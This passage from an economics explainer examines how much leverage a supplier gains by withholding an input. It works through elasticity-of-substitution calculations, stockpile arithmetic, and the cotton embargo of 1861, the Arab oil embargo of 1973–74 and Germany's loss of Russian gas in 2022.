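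When σ is 1 or less, the loss is total, as it was for the café without bread. The table below shows how a firm reaches that point as the supplier withholds more of the input. It again assumes a spending share of 5 per cent, but keeps the amounts of all other inputs fixed.

| Share of the input withheld | Output lost when σ is 0.5 | Output lost when σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 31% | 6.7% |
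| 99% | 83% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 9.8% |

The last loss is 9.8 per cent rather than 5 because this firm doesn't spend the money it saves on more of the other inputs. When σ is 2, the other inputs can replace the missing one, though less well. When σ is 0.5, each remaining unit becomes so valuable that no amount of the other inputs can make up for losing the last ones. When σ is exactly 1, the borderline case, the firm still makes 79 per cent of its normal output with a hundredth of the input, but nothing without any.

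A small spending share therefore doesn't prove that a supplier has little leverage. A baker spends little on yeast because it is plentiful and therefore cheap. Its price reflects what one more packet is worth to him, so it is a poor guide to what he would lose with no yeast at all. Economists faced the same problem when they tried to predict how Germany would cope without Russian gas in 2022.

Total loss is still a poor forecast for most cut-offs, because desperate buyers usually find some substitute, even if it is a bad one. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) recommends that models of such extreme cases let the elasticity vary and never allow less substitution than a σ of 1 would. Even then, the supplier's leverage may depend heavily on whether it can stop the last tenth of the supply. When σ is 0.5, a firm that gets a tenth of its normal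 quantity from smugglers or a small rival keeps 69 per cent of its output instead of none.

### Measuring the power of states

Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger use losses of this kind to measure a state's power over its trading partners. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025) defines power as the difference between what the target would have with full access and no demands, and what it would have after being cut off and adapting as well as it could. Like leverage, this difference limits what the target will give up. For a complete cut-off, their formula is the one above in logarithms, adjusted for firms whose output rises less than proportionally with their inputs.

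In their article on coercion and fragmentation, Clayton and colleagues apply the idea to 2019 trade data. For a firm that switches from one foreign supplier to another, they set the elasticity at 6 for goods and non-financial services and at 1.78 for financial services. They halve both values for a switch to domestic suppliers. They estimate that China's power comes almost entirely from manufacturing, whereas financial services such as payments are an important source of American power. The contrast is even greater when America's allies join the threat.

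Their averages for 2019 show that such power can rest on a small share of spending. Countries devoted 5 per cent of their spending to financial services and bought 17 per cent of these abroad, so foreign finance made up less than 1 per cent of the total. The United States and its allies supplied 78 per cent of that foreign finance. By the formula, profits would fall by about 7 per cent if they cut off this supply. Stopping their exports of everything else would cost about 10 per cent of profits, although foreign goods and other services accounted for some 20 per cent of spending.

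These percentages refer to the profits of the firms that use the inputs. In one version of the model, those profits are a fifth of national income, so a loss of 7 per cent of profits would be about 1.4 per cent of income. The result for finance also depends on assuming that domestic banks are poor substitutes for foreign ones. Halving 1.78 gives an elasticity of 0.89, low enough to make a complete loss of foreign finance catastrophic. If domestic banks could replace foreign ones as easily as foreign banks replace each other, the 7 per cent loss would fall to less than 4 per cent. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that these elasticities are notoriously hard to estimate, and they report results for a wide range of values.

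The finding about near-monopolies in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) is less sensitive to the exact numbers. The paper argues that a state with 95 per cent of an input has far more power than one with 85 per cent. At the paper's elasticity for finance, losing a supplier with 95 per cent of the foreign market makes foreign financial services as a whole about 47 times as expensive to the buyer, compared with about 11 times for a supplier with 85 per cent. The paper argues that an alternative with a tenth of the market would let a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. This assumes the alternative can take on new customers without raising its prices, which is reasonable when only one country is under threat but not when many lose their main supplier together.

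Russia is Clayton and colleagues' main example of a target that reduced a rival's power by preparing. After invading Crimea in 2014, it developed a domestic messaging system for banks and built links with China. They estimate that America and its allies supplied about 93 per cent of Russia's imported financial services before 2014 and 84 per cent afterwards. This decline and a fall in Russia's spending on foreign finance roughly halved their estimate of the allies' financial power over Russia. They suggest that this helps explain why the sanctions imposed after 2022 had a limited effect. However, the data are weak. In one series they examined, the allies' share hardly changed, and they describe the evidence as inconclusive in the appendix to their longer article.

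A state can also threaten to withhold several things at once. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by the same three economists, treats such joint threats as the source of a hegemon's power. They matter most when the target would otherwise replace one of the things withheld with another. The café that makes sandwiches from bread and wraps would be in a much weaker position if the baker controlled the supply of both.

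These estimates don't track power from week to week. In the measure, firms can choose all their inputs again after the cut-off, so Clayton and colleagues describe it as applying to the medium run. They leave the question of how long new capacity takes to build for future research. A state that has just stopped its exports probably has more power than they estimate, because its customers have not yet changed their inputs. It may have less than they estimate once rivals have built new factories.

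The estimates in the tariff study by Boehm and colleagues correspond to a σ of 0.76 in the first year and about 2 in the long run. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods. If a supplier with half of the foreign market stops selling, its customers' import costs rise by 15 per cent when σ is 6 but double when it is 2. When σ is below 1, as in the first year, the formula puts no limit on the cost. Tariffs change prices far less than a cut-off does, so the first-year result can't be taken literally, but it suggests that a measure built on a σ of 6 could greatly understate a supplier's early leverage.

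Clayton and colleagues also leave out most indirect dependence, such as the Chinese parts in goods that Vietnam sells to America. *Economic Power in International Trade* covers more of this dependence by calculating power from each country's position in the whole trade network. Clayton and colleagues are still probably right that most threats to withhold supplies are weak, because the state making them controls too little of the market or the target can easily find substitutes.

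### When leverage doesn't fade

A supplier can keep much of its leverage if σ stays low. When σ rises only from 1.1 to 1.2, the loss from going without a 5 per cent input falls from 40 per cent to 22.6 per cent, which is still enough to justify a large concession. If σ never rises above 1, a complete cut-off remains ruinous however long the buyer has had to prepare. Clayton and colleagues give the example of the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced computer chips. A threat to withhold them from China is powerful only while China can neither buy nor build a close substitute. How long that lasts depends on engineering and cannot be predicted from a general adjustment rate.

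As in the bakery town, leverage can also survive because adaptation leaves a permanent loss. After the 10 per cent cut, buyers who have adapted as far as they can still lose 19 per cent of their original spending every year. Suppose that conceding would restore the supply at once and that the target gives future losses the same weight as present ones. If it looks one year ahead, the loss it can avoid by conceding is 38 per cent of a year's spending on the first day and 19 per cent after it has adapted, so leverage halves. If it looks ten years ahead and expects the supplier to hold out that long, the figures are 212 per cent and 190 per cent, so leverage falls by only about a tenth even though the weekly loss falls by four fifths.

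## Is the pressure greatest at the start or when stocks run out?

The calculations so far assume that buyers run short on the day the supplier stops. In practice, buyers can usually first use stocks in warehouses, in pipelines and on ships. The first weeks of a cut-off may then be the easiest, which seems to contradict the claim that withholding hurts most early on.

### How long stocks last

If buyers have *B* days' worth of normal use in stock and lose a share *q* of their supply, they need to take *q* days' worth from stock each day to carry on as usual. The stocks therefore last

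*B*/*q*

days, and the physical shortage begins only then.

Suppose an island burns 1,000 barrels of diesel a day and has 40,000 barrels in tanks, so *B* is 40. Then a supplier of 300 barrels a day stops delivering. The island replaces that supply from the tanks, which are empty after 133 days. If people burn a tenth less diesel, the island needs only 200 barrels a day from the tanks, and they last 200 days. Only usable stocks count, which excludes the fuel that has to stay in a pipeline for it to work.

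The delay gives other suppliers time to expand. Say they increase their deliveries steadily and replace all 300 barrels after 600 days. With normal use, the tanks then last 153 days. By that time the new deliveries have reached 76 barrels a day, so the shortage starts at 224 barrels a day instead of 300. With 80,000 barrels in the tanks it would start at 100 barrels a day, and with 90,000 there would be no shortage at all. In general, if substitutes take *T* days to close the gap, the shortage when stocks run out is

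*q*√(1 − 2*B*/(*qT*))

as a share of normal use, and it never happens if *B* is at least *qT*/2.

This is the best case, because the new deliveries start growing on the first day. If the islanders wait until their tanks are empty to look for other suppliers, they still face the full shortage of 300 barrels a day, but 133 days later.

### Three paths for the loss

The table shows how much of its normal diesel the island goes without in three situations.

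| | Day 1 | Day 100 | Day 200 | Day 300 | Day 450 | Day 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stocks, new suppliers take 600 days | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 7.5% | 0% |
| 40 days of stocks, new suppliers take 600 days | 0% | 0% | 20% | 15% | 7.5% | 0% |
| 40 days of stocks, no new suppliers | 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Without stocks, the weekly loss falls from the start. With stocks and new suppliers, it rises when the stocks run out and then falls. With stocks but no new suppliers, it rises to a plateau. The path of the loss therefore depends on how large the stocks are compared with the speed of substitution.

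Leverage can be greatest on the first day, before anyone runs short, because it depends on the loss still to come. With 40 days of stocks and new suppliers on the way, the island will eventually go without a total of 50,000 barrels. If conceding would restore the supply at once, a government that looks far enough ahead has most to gain by conceding on the first day. A government that looks only 100 days ahead sees no shortage coming on that day. The supplier has to hold out for five months, until the tanks run dry, to put the most pressure on this government, and even then the government expects conceding to avoid a shortfall of only about 20,000 barrels.

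### Why prices can jump while the tanks are full

Suppose diesel costs €100 a barrel and a merchant expects it to cost €200 when the island runs short. If storage and interest until then come to €6 a barrel, he won't sell today for less than €194. Other merchants make the same calculation, so the price rises to about €194 straight away.

Traders usually can't be sure that the shortage will come. If they see a one in four chance of a €200 price and otherwise expect €100, the average is €125, and today's price rises only to about €119. An early price rise therefore partly reflects how long they expect the supplier to hold out.

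It also makes people burn less diesel, so the stocks last longer and the later shortage is milder. Buyers bear some of the loss earlier, though much of what they lose goes to the merchants who own the stocks. Governments can hold prices down by selling their own stocks, as they did in 2026 after the Strait of Hormuz closed, or push them up by filling storage, as Germany did with gas in the summer of 2022.

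### The Confederate cotton embargo of 1861

The slave states of the American South supplied about 80 per cent of the raw cotton for Britain's largest industry. The historian Jim Powell, interviewed in Liverpool University Press' *British cotton and the American Civil War* (2021), says cotton generated 12 per cent of Britain's national income and that a sixth of the population relied on it. In 1858 Senator James Hammond of South Carolina predicted that three years without American cotton would bring England down.

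After the Civil War began in April 1861, the southern states, now the Confederacy, withheld their cotton to hasten Britain's recognition of them as an independent country. They allowed six months for this to force Europe to intervene, according to a passage quoted in Abraham Lincoln's Classroom's *Abraham Lincoln and Cotton*. Infoplease's *Confederacy* calls the restrictions "self-imposed and unofficial", but exports to Britain still stopped in July 1861. Powell attributes this to the embargo, because the Union navy's blockade of southern ports was not yet effective.

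Britain had enough cotton in stock to last for some months. American Heritage's *The highly lucrative cotton crop of 1860 emboldened the South* gives the usual explanation that huge harvests before the war had filled the warehouses. Powell denies that there was a glut and argues that the trade always needed large stocks. In both accounts the stocks delayed any real shortage until 1862, after the South's six months were up.

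No unemployment figures exist for the mills, so *Poor Relief, Informal Assistance, and Short Time During the Lancashire Cotton Famine* (Boyer, 1997) estimates how much cotton they used each week from reports in *The Economist*.

| Period | Cotton used per week, compared with the first half of 1861 |
|---|---|
| Last six weeks of 1861 | 38% |
| First half of 1862 | 67% |
| July and August 1862 | About 40% |
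| 29 August to 16 October 1862 | About 15% |
| Late October and November 1862 | Less than a third |

British mills first cut their hours while the country still had cotton. Powell says they did so because the war had paralysed the world market and suppressed demand. A common American grade cost about 50% more in December 1861 than in June, and speculation was intense in Liverpool, where most of the cotton arrived. According to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Liverpool's Abercromby Square and the Confederacy During the U.S. Civil War*, traders could buy and sell the same consignment up to ten times before it reached a spinner.

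Using less made the stocks last longer. If a fifth of normal supplies still arrived from elsewhere, mills running at 67 per cent of their normal rate had to take only 47 per cent of normal use from stock, instead of the 80 per cent they needed when running normally. The same stocks would therefore have lasted 1.7 times as long.

The low point came about 14 months after exports had stopped, and hardship peaked later still. In the 23 districts that Boyer studied, the number of people on poor relief, the public support for the destitute, rose from 47,000 in early November 1861 to about 100,000 in late June 1862 and peaked in early December. Workers typically applied four to eight weeks after losing their jobs, once they had used up what they had. A family with two small children could live for about four weeks on £3, and Boyer thinks the typical worker had less than that in the bank. Arthi,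 Beach and Hanlon (2022) report in *Recessions, Mortality, and Migration Bias* that about 500,000 people depended on poor relief or charity that winter, and they estimate that the shortage caused about 24,000 additional deaths in the cotton districts between 1861 and 1865.

Britain's main alternative was India, which had supplied 17 per cent of its cotton in 1860. Egypt and Brazil had supplied about 3 per cent each. All three sent more, but not nearly enough to replace American cotton, and much of the Indian cotton was hard to use. Its seeds were small and clung to the fibres, and American saw gins tended to cut the fibres up. Middlemen also added dirt and salt water to increase the weight.

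In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2015) used British patents to show that inventors set to work on the problems of processing Indian cotton. Three types of machine mattered most: gins, which removed the seeds, and openers and carding machines, which loosened and cleaned the fibres. Before the American Civil War, these machines accounted for about 4 to 6 per cent of the patents for preparing and spinning cotton that Hanlon compared. Their share rose above 15 per cent during the war, peaking in 1863.

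The simplest improvements came first. Patents for removing dirt during carding rose early in the war because inventors could adapt existing machines. Patents for gins, which often required new designs, did not peak until 1863 and 1864. The manufacturer Dobson & Barlow took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines and went through four gin designs in four years. Hanlon calculates that the waste from spinning Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30 per cent between 1862 and 1868.

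Prices suggest that the new machines made much difference, though patents alone don't prove it. By early 1862 Indian cotton had become unusually cheap compared with American cotton, as one would expect when mills suddenly had to use far more of it. From late 1862 its relative price recovered and stayed at or above the pre-war level until 1874, even though Indian cotton was still more plentiful relative to American cotton than before the war. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which attracted little new invention, stayed relatively cheap while they were plentiful. In the theory that Hanlon tested, invention can raise the relative price of the more plentiful input only if the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is above 2. An earlier estimate for Indian and American cotton was 1.96, and Hanlon's own was above 5.5 but imprecise.

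According to Powell, nobody in Britain at first thought the American Civil War would last more than a few months. By 1862 some people expected American cotton to remain scarce even after the war, especially if slavery ended. This probably encouraged investment in machines for Indian cotton.

The worst of the crisis in Lancashire had passed by 1863, though the war went on until April 1865. So the loss grew as stocks ran down and later eased, but not by much. Powell puts British yarn production between 1862 and 1864 at 36 per cent of what the market needed. Hardship also fell partly because people left. By the most conservative estimate of Arthi and colleagues, the cotton regions lost 2.2 per cent of their population. The South also suffered lasting harm, because British imports of American cotton remained low through 1870.

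Britain never recognised the Confederacy. Powell thinks recognition was never likely, but Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Union and Confederate Diplomacy During the Civil War* says that Britain came close in the autumn of 1862. The mills were using the least cotton then, which fits the idea that pressure peaks when stocks run out. But the Confederate army also invaded Maryland and had to retreat that autumn, and ministers were following the war as well as the state of the mills.

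Even then, Britain had good reasons to refuse recognition. The loss of cotton fell heavily on Lancashire and its neighbours, but Arthi and colleagues find that it didn't cause a national recession. The people who suffered most were not the ones who decided on recognition. Conceding could also have led to war with the Union, and American Heritage mentions Britain's fear that Union troops would invade Canada. Above all, the Confederacy could no longer restore the cotton supply in return for recognition, because the Union's blockade had become much more effective by late 1862. Britain might have had to fight its way through to the ports.

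### The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74

On 17 October 1973, eleven days after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Arab oil ministers agreed to cut production by at least 5 per cent. They said they would cut another 5 per cent every month until Israel withdrew from the land it had occupied in 1967 and the Palestinians regained their rights. Within days, Arab producers also began to ban all sales to the United States, which was sending arms to Israel, and to the Netherlands. In November they deepened the production cut to 25 per cent.

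The production cut and the bans, often both called "the embargo", had different effects. The cut left less oil for everyone, while the bans only restricted who could buy Arab oil. The international oil companies largely undid the bans by sending Arab oil to countries that could still buy it and supplying the Americans and the Dutch with oil from producers such as Iran, Nigeria and Venezuela. The Dutch government introduced petrol rationing in January 1974 and dropped it within a month. Britain, which the Arab producers treated as a friend, asked BP and Shell for its full normal supply, but the companies refused to favour it over their other customers.

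In *The Prize* (1991), the historian Daniel Yergin puts Arab production at 20.8 million barrels a day in early October and 15.8 million in December. Other producers added 0.6 million, leaving the non-communist world about 9 per cent short. European Community rules required member states to hold 65 days' worth of oil. By the formula above, those stocks would have covered a 9 per cent shortfall for about two years.

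Prices still rose immediately. The Gulf producers raised the official price of Saudi Arabia's main crude from about $3 a barrel to $5.12 on 16 October, the day before the Arab ministers agreed on the cuts. They raised it again, to $11.65, on 1 January 1974. In December some buyers bid more than $17 for Iranian oil, although Iran had joined neither the cuts nor the bans. Buyers couldn't know how far the monthly cuts would go, so many tried to add to their stocks instead of using them.

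The physical shortage took longer to arrive. Tankers needed more than a month to sail from the Gulf to the United States, so oil loaded before the ban was still landing in November. Queues at American petrol stations were worst around February 1974, four months after the ban began. The queues are a poor measure of how much oil was missing, because federal price controls kept petrol prices from rising enough to clear them, and allocation rules left some areas much shorter of petrol than others.

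Some governments made concessions before the worst of the shortage. On 6 November the nine members of the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation and endorsed the legitimate rights of the Palestinians. Japan issued a similar statement on 22 November and warned that it might reconsider its relations with Israel. The Arab producers then exempted most of the Community from the next monthly cut and later promised Japan its normal supplies. These governments conceded within about five weeks, probably more because they feared further shortages than because of what they had already lost. But they only issued statements, a much smaller concession than recognising the Confederacy would have been for Britain.

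The United States continued to support Israel. It did help negotiate an agreement in January 1974 under which Israeli troops pulled back from the Suez Canal, but American diplomats had their own reasons to want one, and it is hard to say how much the oil weapon added. Most of the Arab producers lifted their ban on oil exports to the United States on 18 March, after five months, while Israel still held most of the land it had taken in 1967. They had already eased the production cut at the end of December. The shortage therefore shrank largely because the producers relented, and we can learn little from it about how fast buyers could have adapted to a longer shortage.

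When the ban ended, the oil producers had failed to get Israel out of the occupied territories, but they were earning more than three times as much per barrel as before. They kept most of that gain for years before they began to lose customers.

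## What happened when Germany lost Russian gas in 2022?

Unlike the Arab producers in 1974, Russia did not relent after it cut off Germany's gas in 2022. Germany was also unusually exposed. It got about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia, about half of its households heated with gas, and much of its industry needed gas for heat or as a raw material. Germany could buy oil and coal by ship from elsewhere, but its gas came through pipelines. It had no terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid for shipping.

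### More than a year of cuts

Russia began withholding gas well before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), Gazprom, Russia's gas export monopoly, cut its pipeline deliveries to Europe by almost a fifth from the summer of 2021. Gazprom also controlled Germany's largest gas storage site, at Rehden, and kept it almost empty, so Germany entered the crisis with less gas in reserve. Few people recognised this as withholding at the time, partly because data on gas flows were hard to get.

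On 31 March 2022 President Putin decreed that foreign buyers had to pay for gas in roubles. Poland and Bulgaria refused, and Gazprom stopped deliveries to them. In June it cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent of normal, and later to about 20 per cent. It stopped the flow completely on 31 August. Four weeks later, underwater explosions destroyed the pipeline.

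| Date | Russian supply | European wholesale gas price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | Normal | Below €20 |
| October 2021 | Almost a fifth below normal | Close to €100 |
| December 2021 | Still below normal | Close to €150 |
| Late August 2022 | Nord Stream 1 at about 20%, then zero | More than €300 |
| End of December 2022 | No direct pipeline deliveries to Germany | Below €80 |
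| Mid-February 2023 | No direct pipeline deliveries to Germany | Below €50 |

The gas price rose for more than a year as Russia cut supply, then fell by about three quarters in the four months after deliveries stopped completely. Only part of that fall reflects buyers learning to manage without Russian gas. *The Energy Crisis in Germany and the Design of a Resilient Energy System* (Krebs, 2023) links the turning point in August to news that Germany's gas storage would be full by October, which meant the government could stop paying whatever price sellers asked. The price dropped again in December, when EU governments agreed on a price cap of €180.

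Households felt the rise in gas prices later than traders did, because most had contracts that fixed their price for a time. According to Krebs, the price German households and small businesses paid for gas roughly doubled between January and December 2022, although the wholesale price had been falling since August. A government worried about voters' heating bills would therefore have remained under pressure after wholesale prices began to fall.

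### The dispute over what a cut-off would cost

In March 2022, Germans were debating whether their country should itself stop buying Russian gas. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked in a newspaper interview, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" A few days earlier, Chancellor Olaf Scholz had said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work.

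He was referring to a forecast that nine economists had published on 7 March. In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) estimated that losing all Russian energy would leave Germany's gross domestic product (GDP) 0.5 to 3 per cent lower in the first year than it would otherwise have been, a loss they called "substantial but manageable". They expected Germany to cover part of the lost gas by buying from other suppliers, storing more and switching power stations to other fuels, leaving it with 30 per cent less gas.

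Their pessimistic case used the production formula with a constant elasticity of substitution and set gas at 1 per cent of spending. The table shows the formula's results for different elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost with 20% less gas | Output lost with 30% less gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Bachmann and colleagues chose an elasticity of 0.1, which they considered well below the estimates in earlier research. With 30 per cent less gas, this gave a loss of 2.3 per cent of national expenditure, equal to 2.2 per cent of GDP or about €900 per person. With an elasticity of 0.05, the same formula would have given a loss of 11 per cent, close to the most alarming forecasts of the time. The reassuring result therefore depended on a small difference in the assumed elasticity, and nobody had measured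 how German industry would respond to such a large and sudden shortage.

The size of the shortage mattered just as much. At an elasticity of 0.05, reducing the shortage from 30 to 20 per cent cuts the loss from 11 to 2.7 per cent. Moll and colleagues use the 2.7 per cent figure to argue that even a little substitution protects an economy, but it gives much less protection when 30 per cent of the gas is missing.

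Bachmann and colleagues also used a detailed model of trade between industries and countries, which gave a loss of only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The economist François Geerolf objected in *The ‘Baqaee-Farhi approach’ and a gas embargo* (2022) that this was about a tenth of what major German institutions were forecasting. Bachmann and colleagues also thought their estimate was probably too low. Neither of their models included the further loss when people with high energy bills spend less on other things and the firms that sell those things cut jobs. They rounded their highest estimate up to 3 per cent partly to allow for this.

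Forecasts differed partly because they assumed different gas shortfalls. In a comparison by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank expected a GDP loss of 0.7 per cent if 10 per cent of the gas was missing, while the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, expected a loss of 5 per cent if 40 per cent was missing. The highest forecasts, around 12 per cent, came from studies funded by a trade union federation and a business association. One of these studies, by Krebs, gave a range of 5 to 12 per cent for a severe shortage.

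### How Germany replaced the gas

Moll and colleagues compared Germany's gas supply and use from July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months in the previous three years. Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 per cent of its usual consumption. It increased imports from other countries by about 34 per cent of usual consumption and used 20 per cent less gas. The extra imports and lower use more than covered the loss, and most of the surplus went into storage.

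Norway supplied almost half of the additional imports. LNG from the United States, Qatar and elsewhere made up much of the rest, and most of it arrived through terminals in neighbouring countries. Germany's own new terminals, which the government had approved unusually quickly, supplied only about 3 per cent of the country's usual consumption because the first didn't open until 17 December.

European buyers got this LNG by outbidding others for cargoes that would have gone elsewhere. Other EU countries also cut their consumption, which left more gas for Germany. Germany's adjustment therefore depended on its wealth and on access to a world market that Russia didn't control. Poorer buyers could not have paid as much, and if all suppliers had withheld gas together, there would have been no cargoes to bid for.

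German industry made the largest savings.

| | Usual gas use, July to March | July 2022 to March 2023 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 373 TWh | 276 TWh | 26% |
| Households and small businesses | 339 TWh | 281 TWh | 17% |
| Power stations | 87 TWh | 85 TWh | 2% |
| Total | 799 TWh | 642 TWh | 20% |

Moll and others had expected power stations to cut their gas use by 45 per cent by burning other fuels, but the stations saved less than that. Many French nuclear reactors were closed for maintenance and a drought had reduced hydroelectric power, so Europe needed its gas-fired power stations to make up for the missing electricity. Plans to replace a withheld supply can therefore fail because of unrelated problems that happen at the same time.

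German output hardly fell. It grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter. It shrank by another 0.03 per cent in the first quarter of 2023, then stayed almost flat for the next two quarters.

### Why a country can substitute more than its factories can

German factory managers may have been right about their own equipment. A plant that makes ammonia, the main ingredient of nitrogen fertiliser, uses gas as a raw material as well as a fuel, so its managers can do little to make a tonne of ammonia with less gas. But the country can still use less gas by making less ammonia and importing the rest.

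Suppose an ammonia plant uses nine units of gas a week and adds €10 of value. A factory that makes glue from the ammonia uses one unit of gas and adds €90. Neither can use less gas per tonne of output. The country's weekly gas supply then falls from 10 units to 5.5.

If the glue factory can only use local ammonia, both plants have to cut production by 45 per cent, and the country loses 45 per cent of the value they add. If the glue factory can import ammonia, the ammonia plant can halve its output while the glue factory keeps producing as normal. The country then saves the same 4.5 units of gas but loses only 5 per cent of the value, plus whatever extra it pays for the imports.

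When gas became expensive, BASF similarly made much less ammonia at Ludwigshafen, its largest site, and imported ammonia instead, including some from its own plant in the United States. In July 2022, less than four months after its chief executive had warned of economic ruin, BASF told investors that Ludwigshafen could keep running on half of its maximum gas supply.

German industry's gas use was concentrated enough in certain products for importing them to matter. Moll and colleagues cite a study by Matthias Mertens and Steffen Müller, which found that 300 products accounted for about 90 per cent of industrial gas consumption and that countries traded these products heavily. In slides on *Rapid Assessment of Economic Vulnerability using Firm-Product-Level Data* (2025), presented at RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Müller recommends planning to save gas where doing so costs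 least instead of asking every firm for the same cut.

Between March and December 2022, production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, metals and paper fell by almost 20 per cent. Production in other industries fell only slightly, and net imports of some energy-intensive goods, such as aluminium and plastics, rose. Before the cut-off, many people had feared a chain reaction in which a glass shortage would stop production of bottles, then medicines, and eventually most of industry. The figures suggest that this didn't happen, though they don't show how much of the missing output imports replaced.

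### How much harm did the cut-off do?

Krebs disputes that the economy coped well. German output barely fell, but it had been expected to grow strongly after the pandemic. Over the year from April 2022, output was 4.3 per cent below a forecast made in spring 2022. By the same method, Germany lost 2.5 per cent in the pandemic year of 2020 and 5.8 per cent in the financial crisis.

The 4.3 per cent is above Bachmann and colleagues' upper limit of 3 per cent, but it includes everything the war did to the economy, not just the loss of gas. The war also made businesses more uncertain and led the central bank to raise interest rates, for example. Moll and colleagues accept that growth figures alone can't settle what the cut-off cost. But they argue that Germany could have lost 12 per cent, as in the highest forecasts, only if it would otherwise have grown by about 12 per cent. Krebs answers that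 those forecasts were for a physical shortage of gas, which never came. Both sides were judging their own predictions, since Krebs had made one of the high forecasts, and Moll and Schularick had helped write the low one.

Output also doesn't capture all of the harm. Germany's bill for net energy imports rose from €70 billion in 2021 to €137 billion in 2022, costing the country about 2 per cent of national income. Wages adjusted for inflation fell by 4 per cent in 2022, the largest fall since records began in 1950. Moll and colleagues point out that the original forecast also covered national expenditure, which reflects the higher cost of imports. But they concede that the biggest gap in their analysis was probably that it left out how lower consumer spending would affect jobs and production.

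The government took over part of the cost. It announced a fund of up to €200 billion in September 2022, though it spent far less because prices fell. Its main scheme for gas users paid them the difference between the market price and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour on 80 per cent of their past consumption. A household that normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours and faced a price of 25 cents would receive €1,040 towards a bill of €2,500. If it used less gas, it still received the full amount and saved 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it cut. The scheme therefore helped people without weakening their reason to use less gas, but it moved the loss to taxpayers.

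Krebs also cites an analysis by leading German research institutes, which found that two thirds of industry's gas savings came from lower production and only one third from using other fuels or wasting less. This can be consistent with the claim that substitution worked, because the two measures differ. BASF, for example, made less ammonia and imported more, which may have led to job losses among German chemical workers. The research institutes would have counted this as lower production, while Moll and colleagues count it as substitution.

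#### Weather and warning

The same institutes attributed 6 of the 17 percentage points by which gas consumption fell in 2022 to milder weather. Moll and colleagues attributed less than 13 per cent of the savings to it. The estimates differ mainly because the institutes compared 2022 with 2021, the coldest year since 2013, while Moll and colleagues compared it with the long-term warming trend. The trend is the better basis for judging luck, and by that standard Germany was slightly lucky with the weather.

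Germany also had almost six months between the embargo debate in early March and the day Russian gas stopped completely. Krebs thinks an immediate embargo in March would have pushed the gas price above €300 by April or May and kept it there until winter. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could still have got through the winter. It imported about 100 TWh of Russian gas from April to August 2022 and had about 160 TWh in storage at the end of the winter. Without those imports, it would have had about 60 TWh left, or a quarter of its storage capacity.

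That margin is thin. By their own estimate, a year as cold as 2021 would have added 61 TWh to consumption, enough to use up all the remaining gas. People would probably have saved more if stores had been running low, and Germany could have imported more in the autumn if its stores had not been full. Even so, the calculation shows only that Germany could have survived an earlier cut-off in the weather it got.

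#### Damage that lasted

Germany's economy has remained weak. In February 2026 the German Economic Institute, a pro-business think tank, estimated that crises had cost the country €940 billion since 2020, according to ARY News' *Study: Crises cost Germany almost €1 trillion*. Osna.fm reports losses of about €85 billion in 2022, €140 billion in 2023, €200 billion in 2024 and €235 billion in 2025.

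These losses grew while gas was getting cheaper, but that isn't strong evidence against the idea that a cut-off hurts less as time passes. The figures also include the effects of the pandemic and American tariffs, and they don't separate the loss of Russian gas from the war's other effects, so they don't show how much of the losses Germany could have avoided with Russian gas.

Lasting damage also doesn't necessarily give the supplier lasting leverage. If a chemical plant has closed for good, restoring the gas won't reopen it. Russia's remaining leverage would come from costs German buyers still pay that cheap pipeline gas would remove. In spring 2023 gas still cost substantially more than it had two years earlier, so some of that leverage probably remained.

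### Did Russia get what it wanted?

Russia got more from the threat of a cut-off than from the cut-off itself. In spring 2022 the German government decided against an embargo on Russian gas because it feared an economic collapse. According to Moll and colleagues, many people thought that fear of Russian retaliation also made the government more cautious about supporting Ukraine and imposing other sanctions. When Russia demanded payment in roubles, European governments gave companies no clear guidance, and many companies agreed to pay through a Russian bank that converted their euros.

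Russia gained little after June, when Germany began losing most of its Russian gas. It offered to send gas through Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline that Germany had refused to approve, but Germany did not accept. In December the EU banned most imports of Russian crude oil, and early in 2023 Germany agreed to send battle tanks to Ukraine. The EU left gas out of its sanctions, and in mid-2023 its members were still paying Russia about €200 million a week for gas. This exemption helped Russia, but it also suited the countries still buying.

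By the autumn, Germany also had less to gain from conceding. Its gas stores were full, other suppliers had increased their deliveries, and the main undersea pipeline was broken. Russia had shown over the previous year that it would cut supplies whenever this suited it, so even with a deal, Germany would not have felt safe enough to stop looking for alternatives.

Moll and colleagues think that German leaders had overestimated their dependence on Russia. Ministers had relied on information from the companies that bought the most Russian gas, which had good reason to exaggerate the harm of losing it. One of Scholz's senior advisers said in May 2022 that nobody could know whether a sudden stop would cost 2 per cent of GDP or 10. While the cost was uncertain, Russia could benefit from Germany's fear of the higher figure. Once Russia stopped the gas, Germans began to find out how they could manage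 without it.

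## What happened when the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026?

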